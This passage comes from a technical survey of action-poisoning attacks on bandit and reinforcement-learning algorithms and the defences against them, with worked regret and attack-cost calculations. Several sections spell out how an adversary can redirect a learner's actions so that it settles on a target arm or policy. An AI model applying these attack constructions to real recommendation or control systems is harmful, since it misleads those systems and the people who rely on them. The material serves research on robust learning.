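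The opening is only about half of the price. Once it is over, an arm with gap Δ stays in contention until its noise radius and offset term together fall to about Δ. The offset term is by far the larger of the two, so the arm needs roughly A · D̂ / Δ records. Each of them loses Δ, which makes the total loss per arm about A · D̂, whatever its gap. Solving for the counts after ten million rounds without an attack gives:

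| Gap | Choices by MOUCB | Regret | Choices by UCB | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60,400 | 6,000 | 145 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 11,600 | 5,800 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6,400 | 5,700 | 2 | 2 |
| All nine arms | 167,000 | 52,000 | 220 | 41 |

MOUCB thus loses well over a thousand times as much as UCB when nobody attacks. Using β instead of ρ would reduce the 52,000 by only about 5%, because most of it comes from the offset term.

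This difference is hard to see in Liu and Lai's charts. They plot how often each learner chose the optimal arm on an axis that runs to ten million. By the estimates above, UCB reaches 9,999,780 and MOUCB about 9,833,000. The gap is less than 2% of the chart's height, so the two curves look nearly the same. The charts of regret would show it more clearly if they shared a scale, but MOUCB's axis ends at 0.006 and UCB's at 0.4. These values can't be total regret, since the opening alone adds 27,000. They make sense if the regret has been divided by ten million, which would turn 52,000 into 0.0052. On UCB's chart, MOUCB's curve would lie barely above zero, and UCB's regret without an attack, 0.000004, would be too small to see on either chart.

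Still, losing 52,000 to guard against an attack may be reasonable. A successful attack in favor of the arm with mean 0.6 makes UCB lose about 0.4 per round, or four million in total, so MOUCB is the better choice if the probability of such an attack is above roughly 1.3%. If the adversary only wants to promote the second-best arm, UCB loses about one million, and the break-even probability is about 5%. MOUCB is better suited to long runs, because most of its loss comes early, while UCB's loss under attack grows with every round. In a run of only 100,000 rounds, MOUCB's opening would take up 60% of the time.

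A learner that already knows a limit on D can skip the opening. For clicks and any other rewards between 0 and 1, D can't exceed 1, so the learner can use the index μ̂_i + β(N_i) + A/N_i from the start. This index uses the wider radius that Lykouris and colleagues use for a corruption budget, with A in place of C. If the learner in the experiment knew that all true means lie between 0 and 1, each poor arm would add about A to its regret instead of A · D̂. The total regret without an attack would be about 27,500, a little over half of MOUCB's. D̂ is useful mainly when rewards have no known range, or when their known range is much wider than the differences between the arms.

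### Setting A too high or too low

Liu and Lai describe A as a parameter the user sets to balance performance against robustness. A larger value protects against more attacks but increases regret.

If A is higher than necessary, every confidence bound remains valid, but the regret without an attack grows in proportion to A. In this experiment, it grows by about 17 for every additional redirection the learner allows for. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 3,000 therefore adds about 17,000 to the regret, even though the adversary could never have made the extra 1,000 redirections. With A = 500,000, the opening takes up all ten million rounds, and the learner loses 0.45 per round on average, or 4.5 million in total, which is more than UCB loses under attack.

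Defences against reward corruption involve the same choice. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) studies rewards whose means depend on known features of each option. Its learner gives less weight to a record when it has little information about that kind of option, so a single false reward can't move the estimate far. This learner, too, takes the corruption budget as an input, and its regret bound contains a term proportional to that budget.

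If A is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may never recover. Suppose the adversary redirects all of the best arm's 2A opening choices to the worst arm. Write μ_c for the mean of the second-best arm. Apart from noise, the best arm's average is then μ_w, D̂ is 2(μ_c − μ_w), and the best arm's index is

μ_w + (A/(2A)) · 2(μ_c − μ_w) = μ_c

This equals the value towards which the second-best arm's index falls as its records accumulate. A few more redirections push the best arm's index below that value. With the numbers from the experiment, including the noise radii, it takes about 6,400 redirections in total to keep the learner from choosing the best arm, a little more than twice the limit of 3,000 that the learner assumed. The learner then settles on the second-best arm and loses 0.1 per round, about a million over the run.

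At that point the adversary can stop attacking, which it can't do against UCB. MOUCB's index has no term that grows with the round number, so the best arm's index stays below the second-best arm's. The learner therefore collects no new records that could correct the false average.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar all-or-nothing pattern for the elimination learner with the C/N term. Its regret bound holds for every attack up to the budget entered, but under a larger attack the learner can permanently drop the best arm, and its regret may be proportional to T. In both algorithms, the extra width that protects the best arm depends on a number that someone has to choose before the first round.

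## 2021 to 2023: redirected actions with contexts, states and continuous choices

MOUCB keeps one average per arm, so it can learn how well a headline does with visitors in general, but not which visitors like it. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features of the visitor before it chooses. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, applied their redirection attack to the linear version of this problem. Each round has a context x, a list of d numbers describing the features, and each arm i has d coefficients, θ_i. The arm's true mean in that context is ⟨x, θ_i⟩, the sum of each feature times its coefficient.

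### Redirected rewards in a regression

The learner estimates θ_i by ridge regression on the rounds in which it chose arm i:

θ̂_i = V_i⁻¹ · Σ_k r_k x_k, where V_i = λI + Σ_k x_k x_kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that makes V_i invertible. V_i takes the place of the count N_i. If d is 1 and every context equals 1, V_i is N_i + λ, and the estimate is nearly the arm's average.

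LinUCB, the contextual counterpart of UCB, chooses the arm with the largest value of

⟨x, θ̂_i⟩ + β · √(xᵀ V_i⁻¹ x)

The square root is the uncertainty of context x for arm i and corresponds to 1/√N_i. It is small if the learner has often chosen arm i in similar contexts.

When an adversary redirects some of these rounds, the estimation error has three parts:

θ̂_i − θ_i = V_i⁻¹ Σ_k x_k ⟨x_k, θ_executed − θ_i⟩ + V_i⁻¹ Σ_k x_k · noise_k − λ V_i⁻¹ θ_i

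The last part comes from λ and shrinks with more data. The first part is the offset, and only redirected rounds contribute to it. If the adversary redirects a fixed share p of the choices of arm i to arm j, whatever the context, the estimate approaches (1 − p)θ_i + pθ_j, a mixture of the two coefficient vectors.

An adversary that picks its rounds by context can bias estimates even for contexts it never attacks. Suppose 20% of visitors click on headline A and 5% on headline C, regardless of age. The site codes three equally large age groups as −1, 0 and 1 and fits a straight line to A's click rate. The adversary shows C instead of A to everyone in the oldest group. A's recorded click rates are then 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, and the fitted line predicts 0.225, 0.15 and 0.075. The prediction for the youngest group is too high, although the adversary never changed that group's records. It even exceeds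 the true click rates of both headlines, whereas a mixture mean always lies between the true means.

### Making every other arm look like a weaker target

The adversary wants the learner to choose a target arm, K, in nearly every context. Redirecting all other choices to the worst arm causes a problem here, because the worst arm may differ between contexts. The learner's observed rewards for those choices would then follow the minimum of several linear functions, which is usually not linear, so its regression could predict rewards that are too high or too low.

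Liu and Lai's attacker avoids this by randomizing. Write a for the target's mean in the current context and m for the lowest mean of any arm. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker executes the target with probability ε and the worst arm otherwise, where

ε = ((1 − α)a − m) / (a − m)

The learner's expected reward is then εa + (1 − ε)m = (1 − α)a. Since a = ⟨x, θ_K⟩, this reward equals ⟨x, (1 − α)θ_K⟩ in every context, and the regression's estimate of the arm's coefficients converges to (1 − α)θ_K. Every non-target arm therefore appears to give the target arm's reward reduced by a fraction α.

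For example, suppose the target's click rate for one visitor is 0.10, the worst arm's is 0.02 and α = 0.2. Then ε is 0.75, and every non-target arm appears to have a click rate of 0.08, which is 20% below the target's. If the rates for another visitor are 0.30 and 0.03, ε is about 0.78 and the non-target arms appear to have a click rate of 0.24, again 20% below the target's.

The construction requires positive means and a target that is never the worst arm. More precisely, m must be at most (1 − 2α)a in every context, which keeps ε between 1/2 and 1 − α. When the learner chooses another arm, the attacker therefore executes the target instead at least half the time.

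Because the manipulated rewards still follow a linear model, any learner with low regret in such models will be misled. Each non-target choice seems to lose at least αγ, where γ is the target's lowest mean in any context. The learner can't make many such choices without violating its own regret guarantee. For LinUCB, the count follows from the usual argument. Arm i can win only if its uncertainty times B is at least αγ, where B adds up LinUCB's bonus factor β and the corresponding factor for the error of the manipulated estimate. The squared uncertainties in the rounds when LinUCB chooses arm i add up to at most 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)), where L is the maximum length of a context vector. Therefore

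N_i ≤ 2d · B² · log(1 + TL²/(dλ)) / (αγ)²

B² itself grows like log T, so an attacker who knows all the coefficients redirects on the order of log² T rounds.

An attacker who doesn't know them can estimate them during the attack. As in the attack on UCB, it treats the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound as the worst one. To correct for its own random choices, it uses importance weighting, which weights each reward by one over the probability with which it executed that arm. The attacker still needs to know a valid α. Liu and Lai prove that this attacker can make LinUCB choose the target in all but O(log³ T) rounds, and that the number of actions it changes is of the same order.

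They tested both attacks on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes (Jester) and films (MovieLens), with ten arms, six features, a million rounds and ten runs each. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner chose the target, as a range over the three data sets:

| Learner | No attack | Attacker knows the coefficients | Attacker estimates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.2–0.6% | 97.2–98.2% | 93.5–97.3% |
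| LinUCB | 0.9–1.7% | 91.2–98.1% | 87.5–91.6% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5–1.8% | 90.8–98.1% | 82.5–91.8% |

The attacks work, but they redirect a much larger share of rounds than the attack on UCB without contexts, which redirected well under 1%. On the synthetic data, LinUCB made about 84,000 non-target choices against the attacker who estimates, and the attacker redirected most of them. The theorems' bounds are too loose to predict these numbers. With the synthetic experiment's settings, even the smaller bound, for an attacker who knows the coefficients, exceeds four million redirected rounds in a run of one million.

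A revised version of *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2022) varied the share of contexts in which the target is the worst arm from 0.1% to 50%, and the number of actions the attacker had to change rose in proportion. A few such contexts are therefore no obstacle in practice, though the paper also proves that an unfavorable sequence of them can rule out any attack on LinUCB that changes few actions.

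RobustBandit, a learner that Ding and colleagues built to withstand altered rewards and contexts, also failed when attacked in the revised version. Liu and Lai point to its regret bound, which grows like C√T, where C is the amount of corruption. With a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so the bound is useless once C reaches about 1,000, and the attack causes far more corruption than that.

### Less weight for uncertain records

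The factor √T comes from a crude step in the analysis of such learners. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) removes it. In its model, all options share one coefficient vector θ, and each option has its own feature vector. In round k, the learner chooses an option with feature vector x_k and records ⟨x_k, θ⟩ + noise + c_k. The adversary picks the change c_k after seeing the learner's choice, and the sizes of these changes add up to at most C.

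It is convenient to measure the error of the estimate in the regression norm, ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error of any prediction ⟨x, θ̂⟩ is at most

(uncertainty of x) · ‖θ̂ − θ‖_V

so a single limit on the norm gives a confidence interval for every option.

In the regression norm, the adversary's changes contribute at most Σ_k |c_k| · u_k, where u_k is the uncertainty of the option chosen in round k. Earlier analyses bounded this sum by a constant times C by replacing every u_k with its largest possible value, L/√λ. This bound is loose for ordinary arms without features. An arm's uncertainty is about 1/√N, so the bound widens the interval by an amount of order C/√N, although the changes can shift the arm's average by at most C/N.

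The loss is due to records with a large u_k, those of options the learner had hardly tried. He and colleagues therefore give each record a weight,

w_k = min(1, τ/u_k)

and use the weighted records both in the estimate and in the matrix V. (They call the threshold α; τ avoids confusion with the attacker's α.) The learner computes u_k from the records it had before round k. By construction w_k · u_k is at most τ, and it stays so, because additional records can only reduce the uncertainty of an option. The changes then contribute at most

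Σ_k |c_k| · w_k · u_k ≤ τC

The noise is bounded as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_V ≤ σ√(d log((1 + TL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ · S + τC

where S is an upper limit on the length of θ. If the learner sets τ to about σ√d/C, the last term is no larger than the noise term.

A smaller τ would shrink that term further, but it would also discard genuine information. For ordinary arms, the chosen τ balances these two effects well. While an arm is new, its total weight W grows by τ√W with each choice, so √W is about τN/2 after N choices. The confidence radius is of order σ√d/√W, which equals 2C/N with this τ. The weighted regression thus recovers the C/N term from 2018, up to constants and logarithms, and extends it to options with features.

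The regret follows by multiplying the norm bound by the uncertainties of all chosen options. In rounds with full weight these add up to about √(dT), as they would without corruption. In the other rounds, u_k equals w_k · u_k²/τ, and the sum of w_k · u_k² is at most of order d. Leaving out logarithms and treating σ as fixed, the total is

√d · (√(dT) + d/τ) ≈ d√T + dC

The budget C is now a term added to the regret bound, as in BARBAR. He et al. cite lower bounds of order d√T and dC for this problem, so a learner that knows C can't do much better.

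### From corrupted rewards to redirected choices

This bound was designed for altered rewards. To use it against redirection, the learner can treat each redirected round as a change of ⟨x, θ_executed − θ_chosen⟩ in the mean reward. C then becomes A · D, as it did for averages, where D is now the largest gap between two arms in any context. MOUCB's method of estimating D is hard to apply here, because even many records for an arm may leave out some kinds of visitors. But the learner already needs the limits L and S to compute its intervals. If mean rewards are positive, they lie between 0 and LS, so D is at most LS.

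As with the martingale bound for averages, the noise term is valid only if the adversary chooses the executed arm before the environment draws the reward and σ covers the noise of every arm.

He and colleagues assume one shared vector, whereas Liu and Lai give each arm its own. We can combine the K vectors into a single list of K · d coefficients and represent a choice of arm i by a list that contains x in the i-th block and zeros elsewhere. The regret bound then becomes, again without logarithms,

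Kd√T + Kd · A · D

The factor Kd, which is 60 in Liu and Lai's experiments, makes this guarantee rather weak. No learner can lose more than D per round, so the bound is informative only if A is well below T/60, about 16,700 redirected rounds in a million. The attack on LinUCB may redirect five times as many. A learner with this protection might withstand such an attack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Liu and Lai leave the design of a defence to future work.

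### When the action also decides the next state

In reinforcement learning, an action determines both the reward and the next state. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) considers episodes of H steps with a finite number of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. When the adversary swaps an action, the environment draws the reward and next state from the executed action, but the learner records them under the action it chose.

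The learner's estimated transition probabilities are therefore mixtures too. For a given state and step, let N_a be the number of times the learner chose action a, and N_ab the number of those times in which the adversary executed action b. Apart from noise, the learner's estimate of the probability of reaching state s′ is

Σ_b (N_ab / N_a) · P(s′ | b)

Suppose braking leads to a safe state with probability 0.9 and coasting with probability 0.1. If the adversary turns a quarter of all braking commands into coasting, the learner's estimate of the probability for braking approaches 0.7. This may mislead the learner even if both actions give the same immediate reward, unlike in a bandit problem.

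We can limit this offset as before. With at most A swaps among N_a records, the estimated probability of any event is off by at most A/N_a. Since the rest of the episode is worth between 0 and H, the estimated value of the action shifts by at most H · A/N_a, and errors in the estimated values of later states add to this. But the learner needs enough records for every combination of state, action and step. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are 500 combinations. If A is 3,000, the learner needs 60,000 records of each to bring H · A/N_a down to 0.5, for a total of 30 million steps.

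### Attack cost and the learner's regret

The attacker in this setting wants the learner to follow a target policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state and step. An obvious method is to swap the best action and the target action whenever the learner chooses either. The target policy then looks optimal, but the attacker must intervene at nearly every step, and the learner earns as much reward as it would without the attack.

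Liu and Lai therefore leave the target action unchanged. When the learner chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the target action with probability 1 − α and with the worst action with probability α. The worst action is the one with the lowest expected total reward if the learner takes it now and follows the target policy afterwards. Let Δ_min be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the values of the target action and the worst action. The target policy must never prescribe the worst action, so that Δ_min is positive.

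Suppose the target action is worth v and the worst action w. To the learner, any other action then appears to be worth

(1 − α)v + αw = v − α(v − w) ≤ v − αΔ_min

if it follows the target policy from then on. Working backwards from the last step, this makes the target policy optimal in the manipulated environment. Each departure from it adds at least αΔ_min to the regret that the learner incurs there. If the learner's algorithm guarantees an expected regret of at most R(T) in T steps, then

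expected number of redirected steps ≤ expected number of departures ≤ R(T) / (αΔ_min)

An attacker needs to change fewer actions when the learner has a better guarantee. An attacker who knows the environment does best with α = 1, so that every departure leads to the worst action.

To learn which action is worst, the black-box attack, called LCB-H, needs to know what the target policy would earn in the remaining steps. With α = 1, the attacker would learn nothing about this from any episode in which the learner departs from the policy again later. LCB-H uses α = 1/H instead, so even in these episodes the attacker often executes the target policy to the end. Importance weights correct for the episodes in which it doesn't. Each corrected step multiplies the weight by at most H/(H − 1), and the product over a whole episode stays below e ≈ 2.72, which keeps the estimates from becoming too noisy.

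With probability at least 1 − 4p, the cost is at most

H · (R(T) + 2H²√(R(T) log(1/p))) / Δ_min + 307 n H⁴ log(2nT/p) / Δ_min²

where n is the number of states times the number of actions. The first term is the previous bound with α = 1/H and an allowance for chance, and the second pays for finding the worst actions. R(T) must now bound the learner's dynamic regret, measured against the best policy of each episode. This is a stronger assumption, which Liu and Lai acknowledge. They need it because the attacker changes its substitutes as it learns, so the environment that the learner experiences changes too.

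For UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a confidence bonus to each action's estimated value, Liu and Lai prove a logarithmic attack cost without this assumption. They also ran the attack on UCB-H and two similar learners in a ring of ten states with five actions, for a billion episodes of ten steps each. The cost grew like log T and was nearly as low as for an attacker who knew the environment and also used α = 1/H. It was about H/Δ_min times the learner's regret, consistent with the theory. However, the general bound has large constants. The largest possible reward difference in this environment was 0.6, so the bound's second term is more than 12 billion, which exceeds the ten billion steps in the whole run.

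### Environments that resist

In all these attacks the learner estimates each arm or action separately, so the attacker can lower one estimate without moving the others. The attacker has less control when the estimates share coefficients. For example, suppose the learner offers a low, middle or high price and assumes that revenue is a linear function of price. A straight line is never strictly highest in the middle, so no manipulation of the data can make the middle price look strictly best.

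*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a general test for reward corruption in problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test checks whether alternative reward coefficients exist that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged and make every other action look worse by some margin. If none exist, an attacker needs a budget proportional to T to succeed, even against a learner with no special protection.

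They regard attacks on actions as a separate question, but for bandits with bounded rewards, results on reward attacks answer part of it. An attacker who can rewrite rewards can imitate any redirection by replacing the reward with one drawn from the substitute arm. So if an attacker can't mislead the learner by rewriting a vanishing share of the rewards, redirecting a vanishing share of the choices won't mislead it either. The argument fails in problems with several steps, because redirection also changes the next state.

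### Continuous choices

In an X-armed bandit, the options form a continuous range, such as all prices in an interval. The learner can't keep records for each option, so it groups them into regions. The high confidence tree algorithm (HCT) estimates each region's value from the rewards of the options it has tried there, and splits promising regions into smaller ones. *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can exploit this algorithm by redirecting its choices. The attacker uses a tree of lower confidence bounds to make HCT favor the regions that contain a target option, and the total manipulation needed grows more slowly than T.

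Luo and colleagues also propose a robust version, RoHCT, whose regret depends on an upper bound Q on the total attack cost and still grows more slowly than T. The offset term from the finite case suggests that such a learner is most exposed just after it splits a region and turns to one of its parts. A region's average can shift by up to A · D/N, and N is small at that point. The same attack budget therefore does more damage as the search becomes finer.

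*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the attack to continuous states and actions, replacing the single target action with a set of acceptable ones. It proves that an attacker who knows the environment can succeed with an amount of manipulation of the same order as the learner's regret, as in the finite case.

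## 2016 to 2026: learning which arm was executed, or valuing the choice itself

All the robust learners so far widen their intervals because they don't observe which arm produced a reward. Some systems can record this. A news site, for example, can log the headline that actually appeared on the page. If the adversary can't tamper with this log, the learner can file each reward under the executed arm, as Liu and Lai's attacker does.

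The learner then records each reward under the arm that produced it. As long as the adversary picks the substitute before the environment draws the reward, the ordinary confidence radius β is valid around the arm's true mean, with the sample size equal to the number of times the arm was executed. The learner can also use the log to distinguish the three worlds that produced identical data earlier.

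UCB with these records needs no limit on the number of redirections. Each time the learner chooses a poor arm and the adversary doesn't redirect the choice, the learner gains a genuine record of that arm, so such rounds are no more frequent than the usual UCB bound allows. All other losses occur in redirected rounds and are at most D each, so the regret bound rises by at most A · D. In the MOUCB experiment, this would be 3,000 · 0.9 = 2,700, compared with the 52,000 that MOUCB loses even without an attack. To cause regret proportional to T, an adversary now has to redirect a number of rounds proportional to T, because UCB keeps returning to a good arm for which it has few records.

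### When people decide for themselves

Crediting each reward to the executed arm can still bias the estimates if the choice of that arm depends on something that also affects the reward. This is a common problem in medicine, where patients don't always take the treatment they are assigned. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) studies a learner that recommends treatments and then sees what each patient took. It compares three rules for recording the outcome: under the recommended treatment, under the treatment taken, or only if the two agree.

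In one of their simulations, half the patients are rich and take a harmful treatment whatever the learner recommends. They do well with probability 0.75, and would do well with certainty without the treatment. The other half are poor and follow the recommendation. Their probability of doing well is 0.25 with the treatment and 0.5 without it. If the learner recommends the treatment to half of all patients, the averages approach these values:

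| Filing rule | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| By recommendation | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| By treatment taken | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| Only if the two agree | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The treatment lowers everyone's chances by 0.25, but under the second rule it looks beneficial because the healthier rich patients are all in the treated group. Under the third rule it looks harmless. Only the first rule shows that recommending the treatment is a bad idea, although this rule understates the harm by half. In the simulation, the second and third rules performed much worse than the first.

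An adversary can create the same bias if it knows more about the visitors than the learner does. Suppose 30% of young visitors and 10% of old ones click on headline A, and the two groups are equally large, so A's true mean is 0.20. If the adversary shows another headline to every young visitor, A's records come only from old visitors and average 0.10. Each record is filed under the correct headline, but the expected reward given that the adversary left the choice unchanged is no longer μ_A, which violates the condition behind the martingale bound.

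Recording outcomes under the treatment taken can still speed up learning when compliance is unrelated to health. Della Penna and colleagues therefore run three learners, one for each rule, and a fourth that learns which of them to follow. Because the learner that records outcomes under the recommended treatment has an ordinary regret guarantee, the combination has one too. In simulations with 10,000 patients drawn from a large stroke trial, the combined learner saved 9.2 more patients than random assignment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 10.0), while the best learner that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more than random assignment (7.2 to 8.7). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that the combined learner is better is fairly weak. The simulations assume that patients who didn't comply took the opposite treatment.

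### Assigning a treatment and receiving it

The filing rules differ partly because they estimate different quantities. Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, distinguishes the value of assigning a treatment, which is the average outcome among people assigned it, whatever they then take, from the value of receiving it, which is the average outcome if everyone took it. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) credits Sommer and Zeger with a similar distinction in the analysis of clinical trials.

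Kallus gives an example with three treatments. Five-eighths of the patients take whatever the learner assigns, and their expected outcomes are 1, −1 and 0. The others take treatment 1 if the learner assigns 1 or 2, and treatment 2 if it assigns 3. Their expected outcomes under the three treatments are −4, 0 and −2. This gives:

| Treatment | Value of receiving it | Value of assigning it | Value for patients who comply |
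|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | −0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.625 | −2.125 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.750 | 0 | 0 |

A different treatment is best in each column. Treatment 2 would be the best to give everybody but is the worst to assign, because compliant patients do badly on it and the others take treatment 1 instead. Kallus proves that if the best assignment differs from the best treatment for compliant patients, no learner can keep its regret below order T by both standards.

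When an adversary redirects a learner's actions, the mixture mean corresponds to the value of assigning an arm, and the true mean corresponds to the value of receiving it. Liu and Lai's adversary can't select visitors based on their likely reward, so the learner can recover the true means from a log of executed arms.

### Inverting known replacement probabilities

Without such a log, the learner may still know how often replacements occur. Let W_ij be the probability that choosing arm i leads to the execution of arm j. The expected reward from choosing arm i is then

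m_i = Σ_j W_ij · μ_j, or m = Wμ in matrix form

If W has an inverse, the learner can estimate m from its ordinary averages and compute W⁻¹m. *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this method when the learner sends commands to a remote agent over a noisy channel.

Take two headlines with click rates of 0.20 and 0.10, and suppose that each choice has a probability of 0.2 of being swapped for the other. The learner observes

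m_1 = 0.8 · 0.20 + 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.18

m_2 = 0.2 · 0.20 + 0.8 · 0.10 = 0.12

The gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06, or 0.6 of its true size. Solving the two equations for the true means gives

μ_1 = (0.8 m_1 − 0.2 m_2) / 0.6

μ_2 = (0.8 m_2 − 0.2 m_1) / 0.6

If both averages lie within r of their targets, each recovered mean lies within r/0.6, or about 1.67r, of its true value. Restoring the original precision takes 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as much data. For a general W, Karakas and colleagues show that the required number of samples grows by a factor of about 1/s², where s is the smallest singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. In this example, s is 0.6.

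The radius r must also cover random variation in the number of swaps. For clicks, σ = 1/2 is still enough because every reward is 0 or 1. For other rewards, the scale can rise from σ to √(σ² + D²/4).

With two arms, the learner can find the better one without inverting W as long as the swap probability is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both arms look the same and W has no inverse. With three arms, even rare replacements can change the ranking. Suppose headlines A, B and C have click rates of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.18, and with probability 0.2 the site replaces the chosen headline with the next one in the cycle A, B, C. Choosing A then yields 0.164 clicks on average and choosing C yields 0.184, so C looks better than A until the learner inverts W.

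Kallus uses the same equation when the probabilities are unknown but the learner sees which treatment each patient took, so it can estimate W from the records. He proves that this works if the differences between treatments are the same for all types of patient. The example with three treatments violates this condition. Inverting the matrix there gives estimates of −0.875, −2.875 and 1.725, so treatment 3 appears excellent although its true average is −0.75. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) considers learners that also don't see the executed action, and treats it as a hidden variable to be inferred. Any such inference needs additional assumptions, because different true means can produce identical data.

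An adversary can use different probabilities from those the learner expects. If it swaps 60% of choices between the two headlines instead of 20%, the observed gap is −0.2 times the true one. Dividing by 0.6 changes this to about −0.33 times the true gap, which is larger in magnitude and still has the wrong sign.

The remote agent can sometimes correct the errors itself. Karakas and colleagues consider six arms, numbered 0 to 5, where each command arrives either correctly or as the next number (with 0 following 5). The learner and the agent agree in advance that the learner will send only even numbers in odd rounds and only odd numbers in even rounds. If the agent receives a 3 in an odd round, the learner must have sent a 2. The learner sometimes has to wait a round before it can send the arm it has chosen, so it needs at most twice as many rounds as with a perfect channel.

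This bound doesn't depend on how often errors occur, so the code would also withstand an adversary that chooses when to shift a number. But the code fails against Liu and Lai's adversary, which can change any command into any other.

### Lost commands

A channel may also lose commands instead of altering them. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2024) considers a drone or medical micro-robot that fails to receive each command with probability ε. The learner sees the rewards but doesn't know which commands got through.

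If the agent picks an arm at random when a command is missing, the best arm still has the highest average, so the learner can identify it. (Hanna and colleagues write that the gaps between the arms don't change, but by their formula each gap is multiplied by 1 − ε.) Regret still grows in proportion to T, because the agent keeps playing poor arms after the learner has found the best one. Hanna and colleagues therefore let the agent repeat the last command it received. Once the learner has settled on the best arm and a command to play it has arrived, losing later commands does no harm.

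The remaining problem is that the learner may credit a reward to a new arm while the agent is still playing the old one. A simple remedy is to send each command α times in a row and use only the last reward, with

α = 2 log T / log(1/ε), rounded up

The probability that all α copies are lost is ε^α, which is at most 1/T². With a million rounds and ε = 0.2, α is 18, so the learner uses one reward in 18. This raises the worst-case regret of a good learner by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

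Hanna and colleagues do better with a learner that rarely switches arms. It chooses each remaining arm many times in a row, discards the first half of the rewards, and drops arms that fall too far behind. Again leaving out logarithms, its worst-case regret is of order

√(KT) + K/(1 − ε)

The second term is provably unavoidable when ε is at least 1/2. If we treated the lost commands as reward corruption, the corruption budget would be proportional to T and the known guarantees would be useless. But commands are lost at random here, and the learner knows what the agent does when one is lost.

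*Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order of the worst-case regret stays the same even if the agent confirms each command. A learner that knows about every loss still can't try a new arm until a command gets through, which takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average. But confirmation lets the learner stop repeating a command as soon as it arrives, and the learner no longer needs to know ε. At ε = 0.9 and a million rounds, a command takes ten attempts on average, while the fixed schedule repeats it 263 times. In simulations with 50 arms, confirmation reduced regret by a constant factor, and the benefit grew with ε.

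The paper leaves open what happens when an adversary chooses which commands to delete. Repeating commands alone offers little protection against such an adversary. With α = 18, the adversary can delete all 18 copies of one command, and the learner will then credit a reward from the previous arm to the arm it tried to select.

### Checking a limited number of rewards

Instead of a complete log, the learner might have a way to get some data it can trust, though using it takes extra resources. Rangi and colleagues study a learner that can verify a reward, for instance through a secure channel or an audit, and so receive its true value even if the attacker has changed it.

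The simplest method from Rangi and colleagues verifies every reward until the learner has identified the best arm with a failure probability of at most 1/T. The learner then chooses only that arm and ignores all rewards, so an attacker who falsifies unverified rewards cannot affect its choices. The expected regret is of order Σ log T / Δ_i, as without an attack, and the expected number of checks is of order Σ log T / Δ_i², where both sums run over the poorer arms. For the two headlines with a gap of 0.1 and a million visitors, log T / Δ² is about 1,400, which must be multiplied by a constant to give the number of checks. Rangi and colleagues also prove that keeping the regret at order log T requires on the order of log T checks.

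The number of checks depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If the learner is limited to B checks and the attacker has no limit, some problem always exists on which the regret is at least of order T√(K/B). This is consistent with the first result because the arms in such a problem differ so little that the learner can't reliably tell them apart with B checks. B checks may be enough when the gaps are larger.

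For an attacker that also has a limited corruption budget C, Rangi and colleagues extend BARBAR, using the average of verified rewards to limit how far false rewards can shift an estimate. With a fixed number of arms, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the attack then adds at most the smaller of C and T/√B to the regret over T rounds with B checks. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the bound only when C is larger than that. The result holds for an adversary that acts before the learner draws its arm.

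These checks would not reveal a redirected action, because the reward the learner recorded would match the reward the environment sent. If the site chose headline A but the adversary showed C, the visitor's click on C was real and arrived unaltered. Rangi and colleagues assume that a verified reward comes from the chosen arm, which is true in their model because the attacker never changes the action.

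A check can expose redirection only if it covers the outgoing command. If the check guarantees that the system executes the chosen arm in that round, the learner can still identify the best arm from verified rounds. If it only reveals afterwards which arm the system executed, the adversary can deny the learner any records of the best arm by redirecting every attempt to choose it. Checks can correct the learner's estimates, but even a learner that has identified the best arm loses reward in each later round that the adversary redirects.

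### Choosing well despite the interference

A learner that can't prevent the interference may do better to look for the choice with the highest mixture mean, which is the average reward from making that choice while the interference continues. In the earlier attack on three headlines, choosing A brought only C's 0.02 clicks per visitor, while choosing B brought 0.10. B was therefore the better choice as long as the attack continued, even though A had the highest true mean.

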